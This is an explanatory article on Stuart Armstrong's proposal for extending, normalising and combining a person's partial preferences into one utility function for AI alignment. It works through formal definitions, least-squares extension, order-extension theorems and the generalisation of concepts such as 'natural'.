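# Extending and normalising partial preferences so they can be combined on one scale

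## What partial preferences are and why they cannot simply be added

Extending and normalising partial preferences are two steps in a proposal for combining one person's many separate preferences into a single ranking of outcomes. A partial preference, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor or to see a film with a friend rather than alone, covers only that comparison. Extending the preference means supplying an answer for the situations it leaves out. Normalising means putting the extended preferences into a common unit, so that none dominates the total just because it was measured on a larger scale. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, posed the problem under this name in section 2.3 of a research agenda he posted in June 2019. Economists and moral philosophers had long studied the related problems of comparing utility between people and comparing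 stakes between moral theories.

The agenda's goal is a utility function for one person at one time. A utility function gives every world a number, higher for better, where a world is one complete way things could be, including its history. Armstrong wants a function that a powerful AI system could safely take as its goal. He asks only that it be adequate, which means keeping as much as possible of what the person cares about and avoiding disasters, even if the result is ugly. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he described human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and thought underdefinition was by far the hardest problem to deal with. Change matters less over a short period. Contradictions mostly turn into compromises. One example in the agenda is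 an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games. But people have no preferences about situations they have never considered, so somebody or something has to fill those in. He gave the whole approach about a 10% chance of working.

### A comparison inside a mental model

Armstrong defines a partial preference as a preference within a person's mental model that compares a few situations along one dimension, other things being equal. His examples include "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of a mugging. The mental model behind the second contains little besides an alley, a walker and a possible mugger.

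A preference that holds "other things being equal" depends on an unstated condition. *Partial preferences and models*, an early formal treatment that Armstrong later replaced with a more general one, uses the example of choosing whether to walk or run home. Sweden's GDP and the Voyager 2 probe's distance from Earth normally have no bearing on the choice, but if Voyager 2 were about to land on his head, Armstrong would run. The background is therefore irrelevant only while it stays within a normal range, and people's ideas of that range are implicit, incomplete and often wrong.

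Economists usually infer preferences from choices, but Armstrong looks for them inside the head because of an impossibility result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is the whole process, biases included, that turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

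A woman who always walks round an alley may want to avoid it and plan well. She may also want to go down it but get every decision backwards, or she may have no preference and just walk round alleys. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell which is right by watching her for longer.

That much is nearly trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann admit, because their proof uses a planner that ignores its input. More surprisingly, preferring simple explanations does not help. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives an account about as simple as the true one, and some degenerate accounts are simpler than anything a sensible observer would propose. This second claim is less rigorous than the first, because it depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it only for "reasonable" languages. Even so, the choice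 of programming language would be a poor basis for claiming that preferences can be inferred from behaviour.

Economists run into a related limit even with people who plan well. A review of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), starts from how often a person takes each action in each situation. Write π(a|s) for how often she takes action a in situation s, and Q(s,a) for the long-run value of doing so. Then

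log( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

and the first thing an observer recovers is a set of differences in value between actions. Getting from there to the rewards and beliefs behind them takes further assumptions. Sometimes these come cheap. One group of researchers studying professional tennis players took winning a game to be worth 1 and losing it 0, put some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, and could then work out what servers believed about their chances with different serves. It is hard to think of an equally safe assumption about what a whole life is for.

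Armstrong defines the judgements in people's mental models as their preferences. He acknowledges that this is an assumption, and that no fact about the world forces anyone to accept it. Under this definition, two people who behave identically in every circumstance might still have different preferences, if different thoughts lead them to that behaviour.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, suggests that this approach moves much of the difficulty into eliciting the preferences. An AI system would have to recover both the verdict ("this is worse than that") and the model in which the person reached it, and that may already require the ability to understand people in human terms. This seems right, since all the later steps take the partial preferences as given and nobody yet knows how to read them out of a brain.

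### Eliciting them, and how strongly people hold them

A person has perhaps one mental model in mind at any moment, and the rest have to be prompted. Armstrong's prompt is the one-step hypothetical, a description of an imagined situation that is brief enough to do little to change the person who hears it. It could come from a friend's question, an email or a television in the background. According to *One-step hypothetical preferences*, the person only needs to think about it, not answer. One of its questions is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them today. There are far too many possible prompts for anyone to try them all, so the AI system would have to estimate the person's reactions.

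A reader asked whether such questions reveal a preference or create one, and the reply was "a bit of both". Armstrong expects the reactions to shift with phrasing and timing more than they do for everyday questions, but he also expects the pattern of shifts to carry information. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) allows one question, or at most two, before a person's attitude changes and taints the later data. A commenter asked whether the original answer might be the tainted one instead, and the method doesn't settle that. Preferring first reactions is a choice to stay close to the person as she is now, and someone who trusts reflection more would choose differently.

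Not every reaction counts as a partial preference. Armstrong imagines that a supposed relic of the True Cross is inside Notre-Dame during the 2019 fire, and that ten firefighters can save it, with a 10% chance that all ten die. He considers the relic's history, the feelings of believers, the risks that firefighters accept, and the thought that a 10% chance of ten deaths is roughly equivalent to one certain death. He concludes that the relic isn't worth it. This conclusion combines several partial preferences with views about how to reason, and no single model contains it. "It's never worth a life to save a mere object" would be simple, because it makes one comparison within one model. The distinction matters because entering the composite conclusion as a further preference would count its ingredients twice.

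Reactions also vary in strength. A mild wish for company at the cinema and an overwhelming desire for chocolate are both partial preferences, but they should not count equally. A preference's weight is how strongly someone holds it relative to her other preferences. Formally, a judgement has a sign, which indicates which situation the person thinks is better, and a magnitude, which gives the weight. *One-step hypothetical preferences* acknowledges that the magnitude is difficult to define.

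### Why aim for a utility function

Human preferences look nothing like a utility function, but Armstrong favours utility functions mainly because he thinks they are stable. He expects people, and certainly AI systems, to become able to modify their own preferences, and he thinks preferences of any other form will then drift. In the Future of Life Institute interview he describes a diner who trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie, then cherry pie for maple pie, and who would on the same instincts trade maple pie for mousse. She may go round once before she notices the circle, finds it ridiculous and stops, and which dessert she ends up with depends on the order of the offers. The pressure to avoid such circles pushes agents towards consistency anyway (Armstrong thinks it has already made some investment bankers into near-maximisers of expected money). *A theory of human values*, a forerunner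 of the agenda, therefore concludes that it is better to start with an adequate utility function than to hope that random drift will end at one. A lesser reason for using utility functions is that they carry over from one agent or situation to another more easily than other goals do.

The dessert story gives only limited support for using a utility function. The diner stops losing as soon as she notices that her preferences are circular, without having to rank every possible world. Her choice still depends on the order of events, but some people might not mind that. When Lucas Perry, the interviewer, raised this, Armstrong answered that a utility function can include even a preference for order-dependence, by making the value of an outcome depend on what came before. He added that a utility function can represent a rule-based morality by assigning 1 to obeying all the rules and 0 to breaking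 any. This flexibility weakens the recommendation to use a utility function, because if nearly any pattern of preference can be written as one, the recommendation gives little guidance about which one to build. Armstrong also concedes that such functions may lack the properties people usually expect of them.

Readers of the agenda also doubted whether a utility function is the right kind of object. One imagined building a robot that accepts correction from its operators, using a detector that scores decision processes for that trait. Because a utility function scores worlds instead, the builder would have to translate from worlds to decision processes and from scores to utilities, and each translation could introduce errors. The same reader accepted that some formal way of combining preferences is necessary and that a utility function is a possible end product. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*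 (2024) goes further and disputes that expected utility theory is the right standard for people or AI, partly because some values may be incomparable. The stability argument does not directly refute this objection, since it shows that doing without a utility function has a drawback, but that drawback may be acceptable.

### No natural zero, no natural unit

Partial preferences written as small utility functions cannot simply be added to get an overall utility function, because the numbers in a utility function have no fixed scale. Multiplying them all by 10, or adding 100 to each, leaves every preference they express unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann call this freedom unproblematic, which is true for a single function. But when two functions are added, rescaling one of them can change which outcome has the higher total.

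Suppose U and V are the utility functions for two of a person's preferences, and X and Y are two worlds. U is 1 higher in X than in Y, and V is 2 higher in Y than in X.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 2 |
| U + V | 1 | 2 |
| 10U + V | 10 | 2 |

The plain sum ranks Y first. Multiplying U by 10 puts X first, even though 10U expresses the same preference as U. The ranking flips once the multiplier exceeds 2, and the preference itself does not determine which multiplier to use.

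Adding weights does not solve this problem, because counting U ten times as heavily has the same effect on the total as writing U in a unit ten times smaller. "Ten times the weight" therefore means nothing until the two functions share a unit. This is why Armstrong normalises the functions first, then applies the weights, then adds.

The choice of zero point doesn't affect rankings in a sum, because adding 100 to U raises both totals by 100. It does matter with other ways of combining preferences. *A theory of human values* suggests that some preferences, those about what sort of person one is, might combine better under a smooth minimum, a formula that stays close to the lowest value so that no preference is sacrificed entirely. The ordinary minimum can serve as a rough stand-in. If we add 3 to U, the lower of the two values is 0 at X and 2 at Y, so Y wins. If we add 3 to V instead, the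 lower value is 1 at X and 0 at Y, so X wins. A smooth minimum therefore needs a natural zero as well as a unit, and Armstrong proposes taking that zero from the person's idea of the status quo.

### Two gaps and six steps

The table also relied on U and V both having values at X and Y. Partial preferences usually don't cover all the same worlds. The wish for company at the cinema has no value in a world without cinemas, so any sum that includes it is undefined there.

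Giving a score of zero to a world that the preference doesn't mention is not neutral, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If being poor scores 0 and being rich scores 1, the unmentioned world ranks equal to being poor. Subtracting 1 from both scores leaves the preference unchanged, but the unmentioned world, still at zero, now ranks equal to being rich.

So a partial preference does not rank options outside its original comparison, and different partial preferences have no common unit. Econometricians face the same two problems when they learn a reward from people's choices between two options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such data identify differences in reward only "up to normalizations" and only on the comparisons that the data cover.

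Closing the gaps takes six steps:

1. Write down the partial preferences and their weights.
2. Extend each one to a utility function on every world.
3. Generalise, which is the part of extension that decides what a preference's concepts mean in unfamiliar situations. If virtual reality gave a convincing feeling of a friend's presence, would that count as company at the film?
4. Normalise the resulting functions to a common unit.
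5. Combine them, usually by a weighted sum.
6. Check the result for outcomes that the person would recognise as disasters.

Normalising comes after extending because the usual units depend on which worlds a function covers. For instance, the gap between its best and worst values can change a great deal when the function is extended from two evenings at the cinema to all worlds.

Section 2.3 of the agenda deals with the middle of this list. Armstrong worries there about overfitting, since one could construct a utility function that agrees with every recorded preference and is useless everywhere else. He therefore wants to group similar partial preferences and generalise each group until it compares all possible worlds, though still only on its own narrow criterion. Fear of a mugging might become an aversion to pain, violence, violation and theft wherever they occur, but it would not apply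 to music. Then the preferences need a common unit, which could come from a principled general rule or from the trade-offs that people already make in their mental models. Weighting and adding come last, and Armstrong expects the sum to produce sensible compromises.

Armstrong left the grouping and generalising to machine learning, and thought standard techniques should already be able to do it, "with all the usual current problems". This baffled one reader, who valued positive conscious experience but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and did not see how a clustering algorithm could do better. Armstrong replied that the problem belonged in an earlier part of the agenda, on how the symbols in a person's head connect to things in the world, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it. He added that he wasn't sure one had to make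 partial preferences complete before combining them. He told the Future of Life Institute interviewer that he had failed to find a method for putting preferences in a common unit that had all the formal properties one would want, but that several methods seemed acceptable.

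## Turning one partial preference into a utility for every world

Armstrong went through three formal definitions of a partial preference before he had one that could express a preference as simple as "more people smiling is better" in a form he thought people actually have in their heads. The definition also affects how hard the next step is, because a loose one allows complicated preferences that are hard to turn into numbers, but tightening it leaves out things people plainly want.

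### Three definitions and one test

*Partial preferences and models* splits a world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which cover everything else. A partial preference compares two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and ranks the world (y⁺, z) above the world (y⁻, z) for every background z in the normal range. One of Armstrong's examples is preferring a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin. If two worlds share a normal background and differ only in this respect, the one with the ice cream ranks higher.

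This definition allows only two foreground values, so a single preference can rank three smiling people above two, or two above one, but it can't rank all three cases.

A reader found a more technical fault in the definition, which required foreground and background to combine smoothly. The reader built a space of worlds from two Möbius bands, one better than the other, in which the smoothness requirement stops the definition from expressing that simple preference. The reader admitted that the example was artificial but didn't want a safety method to depend on physics being well behaved. Armstrong had dropped the definition by then.

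He replaced it, in *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, with a preorder. This is a ranking ≤ in which every world is at least as good as itself, and in which w₁ ≤ w₂ and w₂ ≤ w₃ together imply w₁ ≤ w₃. It may leave some pairs unranked. Write w(n, v) for a world with n smiling people, where v describes everything else about it. The smiling preference becomes

w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v′) exactly when v = v′ and n ≤ m.

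One preference can now cover any number of smiles, and worlds with different backgrounds stay unranked. But a preorder also allows much stranger structures, including circles. Armstrong's example is the opinion that Australian cities get nicer as one travels clockwise along the coast. He came to think that preorders allowed too many structures and didn't resemble the way people model the world.

*Toy model piece 4 partial preferences re re visited* uses a one-to-one map instead. The map l sends each world x in some set X to a worse counterpart l(x), and no two worlds share a counterpart. For smiling, l(x) is x with one fewer smile. Applying l repeatedly leads down a chain of worlds until nobody is smiling, and reversing it leads up until everybody is. If none of the counterparts belongs to X, the map reduces to the old definition with two fixed values.

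The map also removes the need to divide all worlds into foreground and background in the same way. In Armstrong's example, a civilisation spread across many stars might contain 10²⁰ people, but an idyllic village could not, so "number of people" and "everything else" can't vary independently across all worlds. But "the same world with one person fewer" makes sense for both the civilisation and the village.

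One reader was unsure how to express "I prefer apples to both bananas and peaches". A one-to-one map gives each world a single counterpart, so it can't send the apple world to both the banana world and the peach world. Armstrong replied, in the comments on *Toy model piece #4*, by splitting the statement into two preferences, one for each comparison. The reader wondered whether they had mistaken a composite statement for a partial preference. That may be right, but a person at a fruit stall may well have all three fruits in one mental model, which is supposed to be the mark of a single partial preference. Splitting the statement also means that the two preferences have to be combined again later.

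| Preference | Two fixed values | Preorder | One-to-one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people smiling is better | Only as separate pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Apples over both bananas and peaches | Only as two preferences | Yes | Only as two preferences |
| Cities get nicer clockwise round the coast | No | Only as a tie | Only as a tie |

Another reader pointed out that the map is equivalent to a preorder made up entirely of separate chains and cycles. Armstrong agreed, but kept the map because it felt more intuitive and closer to what people seem to have in their minds. He had no measurements to support this, and he had earlier said that how best to model partial preferences is an empirical question. For now, the preorder is more useful than the map for studying extension, because it covers the branching cases that the map excludes.

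### Equal steps along a chain

The smiling preference sorts worlds into chains, one for each background, and ranks every world in a chain against every other world in it. Armstrong calls this the sensible case and gives it a simple rule. Number the n + 1 worlds in a chain from k = 0 for the worst to k = n for the best, and set

U = 2k − n.

A chain of four worlds gets the utilities −3, −1, 1 and 3. Neighbours are always 2 apart, and the utilities in each chain average 0. A world that the preference doesn't compare with anything gets 0.

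For smiling, the formula gives the number of people smiling minus the number not smiling, since if k of the n people in the background are smiling, 2k − n equals k − (n − k). A village of 10 with 8 smiling people scores 6, and so does a town of 1,000 with 503 smiling people. The person who thinks more smiles are better, other things being equal, never compared the village with the town, so the equality comes entirely from the rule.

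The later post on one-to-one maps instead scales each chain to a total length of 1, so two worlds n steps apart in a chain of m worlds differ by n/(m − 1). One more smile then adds 1/10 in the village and 1/1,000 in the town, whereas the earlier rule adds 2 in both. Within a chain, the choice of rule matters only when other preferences are added, and the original preference gives no reason to favour either rule.

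Both rules space the worlds in a chain evenly, although a ranking contains no information about distances. The result therefore depends on how finely the worlds are divided. A reader demonstrated this with two chains, A < B < C < D and X < Y < Z. The rule gives D a utility of 3 and Z a utility of 2. Suppose the second chain also includes two near-copies of X, each differing from it by the position of a single atom, and the person very slightly prefers X to one copy and that copy to the other. The chain now has five worlds, so Z's utility rises to 4 and exceeds D's, even though neither Z nor D has changed.

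Armstrong replied that all the comparisons within one partial preference should have the same strength, because each partial preference comes from one mental model. The faint preferences among the near-copies would then form a separate partial preference with a very low weight, and Z would stay below D. This handles the example, but as the reader observed, it postpones the work until somebody combines the preferences. It also requires knowing which comparisons are faint, which a bare ranking doesn't show.

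### Branches and circles

Not every preorder falls into neat chains. Someone may rank two options above a third without ranking them against each other, as in a preference for both apples and pears over turnips. For such cases Armstrong gives a general procedure:

1. Merge any two worlds that are each at least as good as the other, and treat them as one.
2. Find the direct links. A direct link joins a world w to a better world w′ when no world lies strictly between them.
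3. Divide the worlds into groups, putting two worlds in the same group if a path of links joins them, whether the path goes up, down or both.
4. Within each group, choose the utilities that make the sum of the squared gaps, Σ (U(w′) − U(w))², as small as possible. The sum runs over all direct links, and the utilities must meet three conditions.

The first condition is that a better world never gets a lower utility than a worse one. The second is that the gaps add up to twice the number of links. Without it, giving every world the same utility would minimise the sum of squares, but the result would be useless. The third is that the utilities in the group add up to zero, which only fixes the zero point.

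Merging handles circular preferences. If Sydney ≤ Perth ≤ Darwin ≤ Brisbane ≤ Sydney, transitivity makes each city at least as good as every other, so all four merge and receive the same utility. When a reader asked about a strict circle, in which each world is better than the last, Armstrong replied that no preorder can contain one. That is true, but it means the formal version can't represent a person's opinion that each city is nicer than the one before. It includes only the weaker opinion that each city is at least as nice as the one before, and so treats the person as indifferent between all four.

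Minimising the sum of the squared gaps makes the gaps more even. Two gaps of 2 give a sum of squares of 4 + 4 = 8, while gaps of 1 and 3 have the same total length but give 1 + 9 = 10. On a single chain, the solution with the smallest sum therefore makes every gap equal to 2, which reproduces the rule U = 2k − n.

The solution is also unique. Suppose two sets of utilities, U and V, both met the conditions with the smallest possible sum of squares. Their average would also meet the conditions. If the gaps in U and V differed on any link, the square of the average gap there would be less than the average of the squared gaps. For example, 1 and 3 average to 2, whose square is 4, while their squares average to 5. The average of U and V would therefore have a smaller sum of squares than either, which is impossible because theirs is already the smallest. So U and V have the same gap on every link.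 Links connect the whole group, so U and V can differ only by a constant. That constant is zero because the utilities in each set add up to zero.

A case with two routes shows how the procedure works. World a is the worst and world c the best. One route from a to c goes through b, and the other goes through d and then e, with no ranking between b and either d or e. There are five direct links (a–b, b–c, a–d, d–e and e–c), so the gaps must add up to 10. The gaps along each route add up to c − a, and there are two routes, so 2(c − a) = 10 and c − a = 5. The smallest sum of squares comes from dividing each route evenly. Each step through b is 2.5, and each step through d and e is 5/3. Centring on zero then gives:

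| World | a | d | b | e | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −2.5 | −5/6 | 0 | 5/6 | 2.5 |

The procedure ranks b above d and below e, which the person never did. It does so only because b is halfway along a two-step route, while d and e are one third and two thirds of the way along a three-step route.

That placement is fragile, because asking the person about one more world can change it. If they place a new world f between b and c, both routes have three steps, the gaps across the six links add up to 12, and every gap is 2. World b then drops to −1, level with d, so the preference for b over d becomes a tie.

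The first condition also has a flaw, because it stops the utilities from reversing a strict preference but not from turning it into a tie. This doesn't happen in the case above. But in a sufficiently tangled preorder, where many roundabout paths pull two neighbouring worlds the wrong way, minimising the sum of squares gives two such worlds the same utility, so a strict preference becomes indifference. Armstrong expected tangled preorders to be very rare in practice, and he later chose the one-to-one map partly to avoid this machinery.

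The reader who raised the near-copies also proposed a way to include the strength of each comparison. The proposal multiplies each squared gap by the reciprocal of the comparison's strength and keeps the three conditions unchanged. Along a chain, this makes each gap proportional to the strength of its comparison, and Armstrong thought the formula seemed to have good properties. But it makes the result worse in the reader's own example. Suppose the two faint preferences have a strength of 0.01 and the other comparisons a strength of 1. The chain from the lowest near-copy up to Z has four links, whose gaps must still add up to 8, and the two strong comparisons now take up nearly all of that length. Z ends up at about 5.6, even further above D (at 3) than before.

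The error comes from counting links. If the gaps instead had to add up to twice the total strength, each strong comparison would keep a gap of about 2, and Z would return to about 2.8, just below D. This fix works for two near-copies but not for more, because of how the procedure sets the zero point.

### Worlds that no comparison links

The person's comparisons constrain the utilities of worlds within a linked group, but not how one group's utilities compare with another's. By default, Armstrong gives every group an average utility of zero, so a world in a group by itself gets zero. For the smiling preference, a lifeless planet therefore scores the same as a town in which exactly half the people are smiling.

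A commenter objected with a more troubling case, in which someone holds two partial preferences. When everyone has enough food, water and shelter, she prefers more social connection to less. If she were in extreme poverty, she would prefer a country with a good social safety net. No world satisfies both descriptions, so the preferences produce two chains, one of good worlds and one of terrible worlds. The default gives both chains the same average.

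Suppose, for example, that the good worlds have utilities of −2, 0 and 2 for low, moderate and high social connection, and the terrible worlds have utilities of −1 and 1 for a poor and a good safety net. Extreme poverty with a good safety net (1) then scores higher than having every need met with moderate social connection (0), a ranking she would reject at once.

Armstrong responded by adding a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met. He stressed that the first two were only ever meant to be parts of the total utility. Adding the third preference works if it has enough weight. Applying the general procedure to it, with every good world above every terrible one, gives the good worlds 0.8 and the terrible ones −1.2. If we add all three preferences with a weight of 1 each, poverty with a good safety net gets −0.2, while having all needs met but little social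 connection gets −1.2, so poverty still ranks higher. The third preference must have a weight above 1.5 for every good world to score above every terrible one. Most people presumably hold it far more strongly than that, so the fix seems safe in this case.

It is less reassuring as a general policy because it relies on somebody noticing that a comparison is missing, and the comparisons most likely to go unstated are so obvious that nobody thinks to ask about them. One-step hypotheticals could reveal only some of these.

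The freedom left by missing comparisons depends on what the person can report. *Categorial preferences and utility functions*, a reply to Armstrong by the reader who proposed the near-copies, works this out for comparisons that come with a strength. If someone prefers cats to dogs with strength 1 and dogs to snakes with strength 2, then she prefers cats to snakes with strength 3, and nothing is left to choose. (If she reported any other strength for cats over snakes, no utility function could match all three reports.) If she also prefers tea to coffee, no comparison connects the drinks to the animals, so the distance between the two groups is a free number. Each further unlinked group adds another free number.

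If the person compares outcomes through gambles, even more is left to choose. A commenter on the reply imagined someone indifferent between ice cream for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of chocolate cake and a 20% chance of going hungry. For her, the utility gap between cake and hunger is 1.25 times the gap between ice cream and hunger. This ratio only relates those three outcomes. To put a second, unconnected set on the same scale, somebody has to choose both the distance between the two sets and the unit for the second.

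Setting the averages equal is one way to choose the distance, and the reader who wrote the reply thought Armstrong's choice was probably the best available, despite being uncomfortable with it. One reason for the discomfort is that near-copies of a world shift the average. In the repaired version of the two chains, where the gaps add up to twice the total strength, two near-copies of X put Z at about 2.8, below D at 3. With four, the extra worlds at the bottom of the chain lower its average, so centring the chain on zero raises every world in it. Z rises to about 3.2 and is again above D. Exact copies have no such effect, because the first step of the procedure merges worlds between which the person is indifferent. The problem comes only from copies that she can just barely tell apart, and any fine enough description of the world will include many of them.

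Armstrong kept the equal-average default in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, where he fits many preferences together at once. He acknowledged there that the preferences do not constrain the relative utilities of unlinked groups.

### Unranked is not equally good

Defaults cause trouble because a utility function can't preserve the distinction between worlds that are equally good and worlds that are unranked. In a preorder, two worlds are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and unranked if neither is. A utility function assigns every world a number, so for each unranked pair it must either place one world above the other or make them equal.

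A small improvement to one option can distinguish options that are equally good from options that are unranked. Suppose a person regards a week in Rome and a week in Lisbon as equally good. If the week in Rome also includes a free breakfast, transitivity requires her to prefer it to the week in Lisbon. But if the two weeks are unranked because she has no idea how to compare them, she may still have no preference after the breakfast is added. A utility function that gives the two plain weeks the same number commits her to preferring Rome with breakfast to Lisbon.

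*Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025), a machine-checked proof, defines two kinds of extension. An ordinary extension keeps every comparison in the original ranking, keeps strict preferences strict, and may turn unranked pairs into ties. A strict extension must either leave an unranked pair unranked or put one of the two above the other. Armstrong's method introduces ties freely, since it gives every world outside the preference the same value, zero. When it turns a strict preference in a tangled preorder into a tie, the result isn't an extension by either definition.

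A complete ranking always exists. Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved this for partial orders, which are preorders without ties between different items. Armstrong's merging step turns any preorder into a partial order, so the result covers preorders too. For a finite set of worlds, we can build the ranking one pair at a time. If x and y are unranked, we declare x worse than y and place everything at or below x below everything at or above y. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle would require y to be at or below x already. We repeat this until every pair is ranked. The proof for infinite sets needs the axiom of choice, but Armstrong assumes that the set of worlds is finite.

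The circle condition is necessary. Zeller and Stevens also verify a result of the economist Kotaro Suzumura that a relation has a complete, transitive extension only if it contains no cycle with a strict preference in it. If a person finds each Australian city nicer than the last, all the way round a circle, no complete ranking can match all of those preferences.

At each step of Szpilrajn's construction, declaring y worse than x would have worked just as well. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, include this in their statement of the theorem: for any unranked pair, some complete ranking that extends the original puts the first above the second, and another reverses them. The complete ranking is therefore unique only when the original was already complete.

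The theorem allows any strict ranking that respects everything the person said. In the case with two routes there are three, since b can go below d, between d and e, or above e. The least-squares procedure puts b between d and e. The chains of four and three worlds have 35 such rankings, and two chains of ten worlds have 184,756.

Dushnik and Miller also prove that a partial order consists of exactly the comparisons that all its complete rankings share. We can use this to tell what an extension has added. In the case with two routes, all three rankings put a at the bottom, c at the top and d below e, so those comparisons came from the person. The rankings differ on b and d, so the method added "b is better than d". It also added the equal steps, the equal averages and the zero for unmentioned worlds. Aryal's *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) starts from the view that a family of utility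 functions represents incomplete preferences better than any single function. Using a family would avoid these additions. Armstrong wants one number for each world, so he has to add something, and the most he can do is choose additions that later preferences can easily override.

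## Carrying a preference into unfamiliar situations

The rules for extending a preference only work if somebody can measure the relevant quantity in any world. For the smiling preference, that quantity is the number of people smiling, which is easy to count in a village. If people have moved their minds into computers and greet each other with drawings of faces, nobody can count the smiles until someone decides what counts as a smile, or as a person. Similarly, a woman's fear of being mugged clearly applies in an alley. It is less clear whether it applies when a stranger online threatens to delete her only copies of her family photographs unless she pays, since nobody has touched her or reached into her pockets. Generalisation means deciding whether her preference covers cases like this one.

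### Grouping by connotation

Armstrong's agenda starts from a concept's "web of connotations", the other concepts that go along with it in normal experience. A mugging, for example, usually involves violence, theft and fright together. Which of them the person had in mind hardly matters until a world contains one without the others.

The first step is to group preferences whose webs are closely related, because neighbouring preferences can separate concepts that a single preference combines. Her fear of alleys alone cannot show whether theft and violence each count separately. If she also minds a burglary while the owner is on holiday (theft without violence) and a fight outside a pub (violence without theft), the AI system has evidence that they do.

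The result depends on what counts as similar. Clustering algorithms can find groups without labels, but Armstrong also suggests taking the categories from meta-preferences. Someone who would like to be free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and the AI system could use that idea to sort her other preferences. For example, the system would extend her fear of muggings into an aversion to violence everywhere if it grouped that fear with her dislike of cruelty, but would treat it as an anxiety to remove if it grouped it with a fear of flying that she wants to lose.

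The second step is to fit one general preference to each group in a regularised way. Regularising means penalising complicated or extreme fits, so that the result doesn't match every detail of the data. The agenda doesn't specify which penalty to use.

### Working through "natural"

Some concepts fall apart almost as soon as they leave ordinary life, and Armstrong's example is a preference for natural products. He would fall back on what people usually associate with the word, such as healthy, traditional and non-polluting, because these carry over to new situations better than "natural" does. (He doesn't claim that natural products have these qualities, only that people who use the word often assume so.)

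Suppose a product scores 1 or 0 on each of the three qualities, and its naturalness is a weighted sum of those scores. If the person has only ever judged products with all three qualities, like carrots from her garden, or with none, like factory-made sweets, then any weights that add up to 1 fit her judgements perfectly. We can now add two products she has never considered: meat grown in a vat, which we can assume is healthy and clean, and an open wood fire, which is traditional but smoky and bad for the lungs.

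| Weights on healthy, traditional, non-polluting | Carrots | Sweets | Vat-grown meat | Wood fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

In the third row, tradition counts against a product and vat-grown meat ranks above the carrots, yet the row is consistent with everything she said. Armstrong has a similar example, in which an AI system learns to sort red cubes from blue eggs. One rule gives redness a weight of −1 but still sorts them correctly, because shape, texture and darkness make up for it. The mistake does no harm as long as the qualities occur together. The system can even sort an object when it detects only colour, by inferring the other qualities from it.

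A penalty on the weights rules out the third row. If we penalise the sum of the squared weights, a common choice, the three rows have penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3, and equal weights have the lowest penalty of any fit. But the equal weights then come from our choice of penalty rather than from the person's preferences. The result also depends on how somebody wrote the list. If the list replaces "healthy" with "good for the heart" and "good for the gut", the fit with the lowest penalty gives each of the four qualities a weight of 1/4, so health counts for half of the total. Near-copies of a world caused the same kind of problem when we extended preferences along a chain.

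More questions can help an AI system learn which connotation a person's preference rests on. For example, it could ask someone who opposes artificial genetic modification whether she would accept selective breeding that produced the same plant. According to the agenda, her answer depends on whether she objects to the technique itself or is wary of that kind of optimisation in general. But if she is then told that vat-grown meat is healthy and clean, she might still reply that she asked for natural food. Replacing a concept with its connotations assumes that the concept was only shorthand for them, and for some people naturalness may be valuable in itself.

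### Fitting too closely and stretching too far

Armstrong worried about overfitting. For example, a utility function could give 1 to the particular carrots a person has praised and 0 to everything else, including next week's carrots.

The opposite error is to extend a concept so broadly that it loses its purpose. If "natural" comes to mean anything that obeys the laws of physics, the sweets qualify too. We can detect that mistake because she ranked the sweets below the carrots. The mistake is harder to detect when it contradicts none of her stated judgements. For example, a fear of being mugged could be extended to an aversion to losing anything against one's will, including taxes, chess games and auctions, and an AI system acting on that aversion might stop her from playing chess.

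A heavy penalty on complexity favours short, sweeping rules and so risks the second error, while a light one risks the first. Engineers normally set the penalty by holding back some of the data and checking which setting predicts them best. That test is not enough here, because the held-back data come from the same ordinary life as the rest. A setting that predicts her views on burglary very well may still go wrong in a world of uploaded minds.

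### Judgements about extreme situations

One-step hypotheticals can ask people directly about strange worlds, such as heaven and hell or a world where plants are conscious, but the agenda gives the answers less weight than ordinary judgements. People have no experience of such situations, and the words in the question may no longer have their usual meaning. A conscious plant, for example, might not be a plant in the sense we understand. Some answers also rest on factual mistakes, as when people imagine that reaching a goal will satisfy them for good. Armstrong acknowledges that this discount comes from the method, and that the person herself may feel completely certain.

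Awkwardly, the discount weakens horror as much as enthusiasm. Suppose someone's horror at the idea of breeding a race of willing slaves has a strength of 10, and the AI system cuts this to 1 because the situation is so unfamiliar. If the slaves would provide everyday comforts that she values at 2, the total favours breeding them.

Armstrong's partial answer is to give ambiguous extreme situations a slight negative value of their own, so that the AI system tends to avoid them. In this example, the penalty would have to be greater than 1 to reverse the result. He also points out that we don't need a theory of how to treat willing slaves if nobody creates them. This seems sensible for strange worlds that can be avoided, but some will come about anyway.

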